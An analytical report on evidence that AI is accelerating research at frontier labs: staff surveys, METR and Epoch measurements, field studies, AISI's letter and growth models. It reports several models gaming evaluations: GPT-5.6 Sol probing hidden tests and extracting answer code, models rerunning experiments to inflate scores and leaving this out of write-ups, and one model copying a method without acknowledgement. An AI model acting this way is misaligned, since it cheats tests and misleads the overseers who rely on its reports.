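If the original job took 100 minutes, Claude Opus 4 cut it to 33 and Claude Mythos Preview to just under 2. The speedup grew seventeenfold, but the time saved grew only from 67 minutes to 98. The time saved is what matters if researchers are waiting for the job to finish. A lab that runs more training whenever its chips are idle gets the full speedup, because it can do that many times more training, though only on code with as much room for improvement as the test code had. The human score of 4 times comes from one person working for a day at most, so a team of specialists with a month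 would presumably get further.

OpenAI both defined the "automated research intern" milestone and judged whether it had been met. It reports that people helped with more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, but this figure leaves out the failures. If agents attempted 100 such tasks and succeeded at 60, people helped with at least 31 of those, so the agents completed at most 29 alone. METR's time horizons count only tasks that a model completes unaided. OpenAI's figure also counts telling an agent where a file is, which takes a few seconds and no insight, the same as telling it that its hypothesis is wrong, which may be the most valuable contribution to the whole task.

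### What the staff say

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about how much AI increased their output. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That last condition is useful because it excludes work that people did only because agents made it easy. Anthropic still expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, since respondents may not have thought hard about the question and METR has found that developers can overestimate their own gains.

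By October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The Indian Express gives 12 as the average, while Infobae gives it as the upper end. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. METR had also found, in a May review, that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It objected to the sample size, coarse questions and framing of the staff survey behind that conclusion.

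The company could still gain much less than the twelvefold speedup for individuals. By Amdahl's law, if agents did 55% of the work that sets the company's pace 12 times faster and did not speed up the rest, the company would go about twice as fast. The remaining 45% might be decisions, meetings and waiting for training runs to finish.

### Has the pace doubled?

Anthropic tests whether AI is speeding up its progress as a whole in its system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks that it publishes at release. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, in September 2026, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. That does not rule out a smaller speed-up, and according to Zvi, the same card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

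Measuring the pace of progress requires a scale that outlasts any single benchmark, since models soon get nearly everything right on the old ones. Anthropic adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one score. Each model has an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and in the simplest version the model's expected score on the benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^−(*C* − *D*)). A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and one whose ability is two units higher should score 88%. The index uses the values of *C* and *D* that best fit all the known results. As the reference note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, this makes it possible to place a model on the scale without giving it every test.

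Anthropic's version of the index uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results link the public data to the internal benchmarks, so its scores cannot be compared with Epoch AI's public ones, according to a companion note, *Epoch AI*. Outsiders cannot recompute the index without the internal benchmarks, and Anthropic's choice of those benchmarks affects the result.

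The next step is to plot the scores against time and compare slopes. If the index rose by 10 points a year before some date and by 19 points a year after it, the later pace is 1.9 times the earlier one. The last step is to estimate how much of the change came from AI and how much from better ideas, more staff or more compute. The plot can't show this, because any of these could steepen the line.

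A newer card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, gave a speed-up of 1.7 times. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's index and estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The uncertainty is wide, as METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October. Zvi notes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single leap and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. A single leap would raise all later scores above the old trend by the same amount, whereas a faster pace would widen the gap with each new model. Zvi thinks the unreleased models rule out the single leap.

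METR's estimate of 1.9 conflicts less with the Opus 5.5 card than it seems to. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Since the pace has risen by 0.9 of its old level, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times that level, which is short of a doubling. The same calculation at the top of METR's interval gives about 2.4 times, well over double. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks, from reading the report and the policy, that the company has already crossed it. The evidence does not settle whether AI alone has doubled the pace, but both Anthropic and its outside assessor now find a substantial acceleration.

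The measurement has weaknesses, some of which METR points out. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may be improving faster on those than on others. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years that serve as the baseline. If the normal rate in the example above was 12 points a year instead of 10, the rise to 19 is a speed-up of 1.6 times. METR is confident, though, that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Because the comparison starts in October 2025, it cannot confirm Amodei's claim that the speed-up began around the summer of 2026. METR judged that AI's contribution grew over the year, which fits his account, but it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

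METR had far better access than outsiders usually get. Over 11 weeks it saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, compute records and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 key staff. It takes no payment for such work, although the labs give it access to their models. But Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a reply that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. That is a fair reason, but it means readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

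There are two reasons to give that judgement some weight. First, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Second, METR found a case in which a lab had understated the acceleration rather than exaggerated it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

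### OpenAI's alternative

In his November essay for OpenAI, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed a different yardstick, perplexity. It measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen in training. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 and has now fallen below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. These small steps accompanied very large changes in what the models could do, and OpenAI concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value.

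The measure needs no rater, and a lab can apply it to each new model for years. Its main drawback is that it covers only pretraining. The curve hardly moves in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3. Zvi explains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that comparisons are also delicate because labs cut text into tokens differently. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so a model can score worse per token even if it predicts the text as a whole equally well. OpenAI changed its own method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for it. The sample of unseen text is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact.

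A fall in perplexity would show that pretraining had sped up, but not why, because agents and a larger data centre could each produce the same fall.

### Five questions for the next figure

1. Numerator: what did the lab count? Lines of code, finished tasks, hours of agent time and points on an index can all rise while research goes no faster.
2. Denominator: out of what? Look for missing failures, for a single convenient week, and for minor tasks that count as much as decisive ones.
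3. Rater: who decided what counted? If it was the lab's own model, ask whether people checked a random sample of its ratings and whether the rater stayed the same between the two dates.
4. Baseline: compared with what? "Without any AI", "with last year's model" and "than in 2024" can give very different multiples for the same lab, and a slow starting period flatters all of them.
5. Outside check: has anyone independent seen the records, and what could the lab remove from their report? CSET found that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Embedded evaluators have now begun work at Anthropic, according to Amodei, and the company wants them to monitor measures such as its automation index, so later values may come with a second opinion.

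## Checking the claim against outside tests and field data

METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up relies on records that Anthropic chose to open. Outsiders can also test released models on tasks they design, and economists can study what happens to software projects once developers start using agents. Neither approach measures the pace of development inside a lab, but together they can test two assumptions behind the labs' claim, that agents can do research and that more work leads to more results.

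### How long a task can a model finish?

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. If *H* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the time a person needs, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*)

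where *k* sets how quickly success falls off. With *k* = 1, for simplicity, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed at 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. These are human hours, and the model itself might need only 20 minutes.

METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025, a doubling about every five months. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. In January METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered the recent values by up to 20%. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months.

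METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used for these measurements. To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and the best models fail too few. When only a few long tasks are left, one lucky success can change the estimate by hours. Adding longer tasks would help, but timing three experts on a month-long task takes three months of labour and adds only one data point.

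METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. According to Newsroom America, it adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Estimated times are less reliable than measured ones, though. If people could do every task in half the estimated time, the model's true horizon would also be half as long.

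Cheating is a newer problem. METR defines it as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

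METR could count a run in which the model cheats as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out, and each choice gives Sol a different horizon. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks and solves 8 honestly, cheats on 6 and fails 6. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% if the cheating runs are left out. Its 50% horizon is below 16 hours by the first method and above 16 hours by the other two. Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for research automation, since a lab can't use a result that an agent got by reading the answer. But it may understate what the model could do if it had no way to cheat. METR cautions that the result for Sol depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating, and that the wording of the prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's text before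 publication.

Even an accurate horizon may be a poor measure of how agents do ordinary work. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google released on how agents perform inside those companies. He finds that agents handle much shorter tasks there, because real work is messier than a test. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

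Naam's comparison has a weakness too. Staff decide which tasks to give the agents, and if they hand over harder ones as the models improve, the success rate on tasks of a given length can stay flat. He also used little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Still, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer, which many research tasks lack, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't show that a model can take over half of a researcher's two-day jobs.

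### Can agents do a whole research project?

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two projects from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The projects were unpublished, so the agents could not have memorised the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors, who knew the questions best, rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

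Two projects are a small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may judge someone else's approach harshly. A rejection also doesn't show how much of the work was usable. If the authors could have kept the agents' code and replaced only the argument, the agents might still have saved them weeks.

Epoch AI's InnovationEval uses a numerical score instead of the authors' verdict. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked agents to invent a better way of training a model after pretraining. It compared their inventions with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours on graphics chips, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

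Fable 5 made no improvement. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods at similar training times and excluded gains Sol had obtained outside the rules, Sol's share of the gain fell to 15%. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying older methods.

The gains made outside the rules came from luck. Both models repeatedly ran nearly identical experiments and kept the best scores. If a useless method's scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's mean. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully,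 which would use up some of the time the agent saves.

Newer models also fell short of the SDPO paper's score, even though their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 did not match the paper's score even when Epoch AI gave it the full text. The models therefore had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one, which is in tension with Anthropic's claim that Claude matches skilled people at well-specified experiments.

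Both these agents and the ones that closed 97% of the gap in Anthropic's own trial had a score to optimise, so the lack of a score can't explain why these did worse. A strong starting method may explain part of it, because it leaves less room for easy gains. The comparison was also demanding, because a published technique is a success selected from many failed attempts. Most human researchers with the same 3,000 hours would probably not have matched SDPO either. Epoch AI has so far used only one paper. Owen and Bye themselves call progress exceptionally fast and think recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

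METR has begun to test judgement separately. For its November update, it asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Newsroom America reports that models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. Reinforcement learning works best when software can check the answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics, so skills such as choosing a research direction may improve more slowly. METR's staff are experts in evaluations, but they are a small group with their own tastes.

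Outside testers also have little time. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten working days before Anthropic released it in September, and tested it on five tasks. One was a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on a limited budget. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing it. Ten days is long enough to measure a model's performance on such a contest, but not to follow a research programme that takes months. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

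### From more code to finished software

Ordinary software developers have used coding agents long enough for economists to look for effects on what they finish. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release takes more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 times the coding for 1.3 times the releases).

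A review backlog can produce this pattern. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and can review 12. If agents triple the writing to 30 changes, the team can still review only 12, so its finished work rises by 20% while 18 unreviewed changes pile up each week. The team can review faster and less carefully, but it will then spend some of the saved time on repairs. It can also let agents review, but its output will then depend on how many mistakes the agents miss.

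When a prototype takes an afternoon instead of a month, developers build more prototypes and abandon more of them, so some of the additional code never becomes a product. That may be a sensible use of code that is easy to produce, and it may lead to better products, which the number of releases doesn't measure. Downloads are also limited by users' time, which hasn't increased.

It is also hard to learn from studies of activity what the same developers would have done without AI. METR solved this problem with a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

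That trial is out of date because its tools were much weaker than today's agents. It still shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all, which is a reason for caution with staff surveys at the labs. In a follow-up that METR began in August 2025, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

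The follow-up probably understated the benefit. METR reported in February 2026 that many developers no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial lost tasks on which AI would have helped most. As agents become more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without them, and a lab running such a trial on its own staff would face the same difficulty.

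Software firms probably gain less from agents than AI labs do. A lab's staff can use its best model months before anyone else, with a far larger computing budget, and they know better than most how to get good work out of it. Much research code only has to run once, so it needs less polish than a product. And when a lab finds a better training method, it can use that method in its next model without waiting for customers to download anything.

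However, a lab also has a queue, because the experiments its code leads to must compete for chips. Most experiments don't improve the next model, and if agents triple the number of experiments, the extra ones might mainly be those that researchers had ranked lowest. The gap between 180% and 30% shows how large the difference between activity and results can be in a neighbouring field, though the figures can't be applied to Anthropic.

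### What an acceleration would look like from outside

If AI is speeding up frontier research as a whole, released models should eventually improve faster. Epoch AI's public Capabilities Index is the best place to check this. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. Agents can hardly have caused this acceleration, because they could do very little research in early 2024. It roughly coincides with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering and with the labs' greater use of reinforcement learning. Because better methods found by people can also speed up progress, another acceleration would not by itself show that AI had caused it.

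The public scores for 2026 show no second bend of that size. Epoch AI, using data up to the start of September, put the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The gain from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year, which is close to the trend given how much such a figure depends on the two models chosen.

That conflicts with METR's finding that Anthropic's pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times its earlier pace. Zvi gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025, so nearly all of it falls after the April 2024 change and already includes the faster pace. If the whole frontier had sped up 1.9 times in October 2025, from 15 points a year to about 28, it would have gained about 26 points by September 2026. It gained 17 between August 2025 and September 2026, a longer period.

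Part of the explanation may be that the two indexes use different benchmarks, and that METR measured only Anthropic while Epoch AI tracks the best model from any company. Anthropic could have sped up while a competitor that had been ahead did not. Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, argues instead that the faster progress shows up only when unreleased models are included.

A fixed delay in releasing models can't hide an acceleration for long. If a lab always released its models six months after training them, the public index would run six months late but rise just as steeply. An acceleration would stay hidden only if it were recent or the delay kept growing. The unreleased models in METR's estimate are recent, so if METR is right and the labs release models of that strength, the public index should start to rise faster in 2027. If the labs hold them back, as Anthropic has begun to do, the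 index will stop being a good guide to how strong the labs' best models are.

A model can score higher on benchmarks without being more useful. In *AI #197*, Zvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways, and he continued to work mostly with Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's opinion, but it suggests that researchers may gain less from a new model than its benchmark scores imply.

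### The AI Security Institute's letter

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has tested frontier models since November 2023. On 29 November 2026 its directors sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, an assessment of where research automation is heading, and his office published it the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) concluded that on the present course "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but added that they "remain highly uncertain" about this.

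The directors also judged that full RSI "has come a lot closer in recent months", as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This point is less speculative than the forecast because it concerns what researchers have shown so far, and it would hold even if AI progress did not accelerate.

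Their evidence came partly from AISI's tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that this was the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete by itself, and that it had fallen to under five months by February 2026. Doubling every eight months multiplies the length by about 2.8 in a year, and doubling every five months multiplies it by about 5.3. The strongest models released since February have improved even faster.

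AISI is independent of the labs, so its cyber results add to the evidence from the labs' own figures, but they are only indirect evidence about AI research. Reinforcement learning can train models well to find and exploit weaknesses in software, because an attack either works or fails. The doubling time had already fallen by February, when Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research by the company's own index. Agents may have helped with the coding by then, but the automation that Anthropic measured between February and August can't have caused the fall.

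Other evidence in the letter came from the companies. According to Inc. Russia, the directors cited Anthropic's automation index and OpenAI's estimate that each of its researchers directs almost six eight-hour workdays' worth of agent work per day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. They also reported that OpenAI's use of agents in September would have cost about twice as much as its researchers' pay, excluding shares, at the prices it charges customers. Like OpenAI's other counts of agent work, both OpenAI figures measure effort, not results. The companies' figures do not become additional evidence when a government institute repeats them.

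According to Inc. Russia, the directors acknowledged that much of the data came from the developers' own assessments, and that they did not know when or by how much progress would accelerate. They thought progress could accelerate substantially as early as 2027. But they also said it could be slowed by shortages of computing power and new training data, and by models' inability to interpret ambiguous results by themselves. That inability is close to the weakness that METR and Epoch AI found in their tests. AISI's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, also notes that there are reasons for progress to slow down as well as speed up.

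Burnham hedged less. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he said that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point" and called for an international compact. He also said that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That is a serious problem, but it reflects how people are using existing models and doesn't measure how quickly the labs are building new ones.

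### Where the evidence agrees and where it clashes

Outside tests and the labs' own accounts both show that agents can carry out long engineering tasks when software can check the answer, but are much less reliable at choosing a question, interpreting an unclear result or reporting honestly that an idea failed. These weaknesses are probably real, because they were found both by companies that want to advertise their agents and by outsiders looking for faults. OpenAI and Anthropic also say that people still set the priorities.

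AI agents can fail at whole projects and still speed up research a lot. By Amdahl's law, agents that are fast enough can double the pace of research even if they are useless at nearly half of the work. The rejected NeurIPS projects and the 15% on InnovationEval are therefore good evidence that the models tested could not run a research programme alone, but weak evidence against METR's estimate for Anthropic. Both tests also used older models than the ones Anthropic's staff had by October.

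The field data are harder to reconcile with the labs' larger claims. Developers write far more code but finish only somewhat more software, and they have misjudged their own speed before. A twelvefold gain in individual productivity at Anthropic is therefore hard to accept based on a Slack poll, though the company's pace could have doubled.

The outside evidence doesn't settle how large the recent acceleration is. METR saw it in Anthropic's unreleased models, while Epoch AI's index of public models shows steady growth. METR had more direct evidence, but readers can check much less of it. For now, the evidence for a substantial acceleration is stronger at Anthropic than across the industry.

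## Calculating whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, it may not be able to raise it further, because feedback alone doesn't guarantee acceleration. Better computer chips, for example, power better tools for designing chips, yet the industry has needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the research organisation Forethought explains in words when such a loop speeds up growth, but the condition is easier to see in an equation.

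### A race between effort and difficulty

Let *S* be software quality, meaning how much a lab gets out of a given stock of chips. If *S* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good model. Let *R* be research effort. A standard model from the economics of innovation then gives

growth rate of *S* = *a* · *R*^λ · *S*^(−β)

where *a* is a constant. The exponent λ measures the gain from more effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth, and at lower values they produce less than that, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of *S* halves the growth that the same researchers can achieve.

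While people do the research, growth slows unless the lab keeps hiring. Now suppose AI does all of it, on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling *S* doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so *R* = *kS* for some constant *k*. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth rate of *S* = *a* · (*kS*)^λ · *S*^(−β) = *a* · *k*^λ · *S*^(λ−β)

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, or *r*. The acceleration sustains itself only if *r* is above 1, in which case growth speeds up as the software improves. If *r* is below 1, growth slows down, even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising.

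Each doubling of *S* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1, small differences in λ add up quickly:

| λ | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take | If the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long as the last | 30 times as long as the first | 15 years |
| 1.0 | As long as the last | 10 times as long as the first | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long as the last | 5.8 times as long as the first | 2.9 years |

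At λ = 1.2, doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 times the length of the first, or just under four years. Software can't become infinitely good, so the equation must stop holding before then. The equation can therefore show whether progress is speeding up, but not how far it will go.

It may be hard to tell when a lab crosses the threshold. At λ = 1.2, growth rises by only 15% with each doubling of *S*, which is far too little to show up in an estimate as uncertain as METR's for Anthropic, which ranges from 1.5 to 2.8. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a different model. Its threshold is like that of an epidemic, which spreads if each case causes more than one new case. A lab can pass the threshold before anyone sees an acceleration, and a lab still below it can progress very fast for other reasons.

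### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can't observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate their ratio, *r*, from past growth rates. If software has improved at a steady rate, the growth in effort must have just offset the growth in difficulty, so *r* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if software improves by 20% a year while effort grows by 10%, *r* is about 2.

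In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for three subfields of AI, measuring effort by the number of people who had published papers in each. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes values below 1, at which the acceleration would die out. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

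These estimates reached a much larger audience on 28 September 2026, when more than 20 researchers relied on them in a warning to governments, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). They use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI compressing years of advances into months or less.

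Chan and colleagues averaged the three central estimates and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and growth becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. They assumed the first doubling takes 4.5 months, so growth would reach that pace about 17 months after AI has taken over all the research. A year's progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks.

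The 17-month figure depends heavily on these inputs. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. This is odd because Chan and colleagues also expect additional researchers to duplicate some of each other's work, which would put λ below 1. The most likely explanation is that chips became more plentiful in the same years and the estimate of the researchers' contribution includes some of the resulting progress. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the growth in compute could bias *r* upwards in this way. With a λ of 1 and the same β, *r* would be 0.99 and there would be no acceleration.

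*r* could also be higher than the estimates. Most of them leave out improvements made after pretraining. They also treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, though even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

Fixed hardware also makes the overall speedup smaller than tenfold. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which simulates the same loop, attributes half of recent AI progress to better software and half to more compute. If compute stops growing, progress therefore starts at half of today's pace, and software that improves ten times faster makes AI as a whole improve only five times faster. A year's progress would take ten weeks instead of five.

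### A large jump can matter even below the threshold

Chan and colleagues also estimated how many automated researchers one lab could run. OpenAI has enough chips to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. If that estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people who work at frontier labs now. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

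An increase of this size could matter a great deal even if *r* is below 1. Suppose that automation multiplies research effort by 100 almost overnight, with λ = 0.7 and β = 1. The growth rate jumps about 25-fold and then starts to fall, but it doesn't return to its old level until the software is more than 40,000 times better. That takes about 2.3 years if a doubling used to take six months. This calculation ignores every bottleneck, so the real effect would be smaller. But a government coping with the consequences may still care more about how much progress happens before the acceleration fades than about whether it lasts forever.

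### Is the loop strong enough today?

The calculation has assumed that AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines how close the labs are to a self-sustaining acceleration now, while people still do part of it. If a 1% improvement in software raises research effort by *e*%, the growth rate varies as *S*^(*e*λ−β), and the acceleration sustains itself when *e* × *r* > 1. With full automation on fixed chips, *e* is 1. At present it is probably lower, because better software doesn't give a lab more people or chips.

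They set *r* at 1, because software became about three times more efficient each year while staff numbers and computing capacity also grew about threefold. To estimate *e*, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index. Raising a model's score by one point takes about 15% more compute, or software that is about 15% more efficient. For the loop to sustain itself, the extra point must therefore increase research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

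The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Cunningham and colleagues combine this 16-point gap with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. That makes *e* about 0.56, well below the threshold. To reach the threshold, researchers would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive over those 16 points.

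The conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and their fourfold gain was probably an overestimate. It also covered only people's work, while research needs chips too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the fourfold gain applied to only a third of the inputs, total effort rose by a factor of about 1.6, or 3% per point.

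The threshold would be lower if software were improving faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the improvement at about ten times a year instead of three. If effort still grows threefold a year, *r* rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to between 7% and 8% a point. The 9% would then be enough, but the 3% would not.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which agents improved enormously. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first 10 points raised productivity from 1 to 1.5 times and the last 6 raised it from 1.5 to 4 times. Each early point would have added 4% and each later one 18%, so the loop would already have crossed the threshold even though the average was 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

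In Anthropic's October polls, staff reported being twice as productive as they had been with Claude Mythos 5, which hints at such a rise. If that doubling is real, the loop would be above the threshold if the best internal model scored less than 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the index. If only a third of the inputs benefited, the gap would have to be less than 1.5 points. Because the polls were informal, they justify little beyond measuring the effect properly.

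In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. The most important missing number, which no lab has published, is how much labs spend on running AI for their own research compared with people and experiments. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, but the current share can't be calculated without the starting level.

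### Chips for experiments

A million AI researchers would produce many more ideas, but if the hardware stayed fixed, they would have no more chips to test them on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while final training runs took 10%. Whether a shortage of compute would stop the acceleration depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

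Economists often describe this with a formula that combines two inputs. Set today's amounts of research labour *L* and compute for experiments *E* to 1. With equal weight on each,

pace of research = (½*L*^ρ + ½*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

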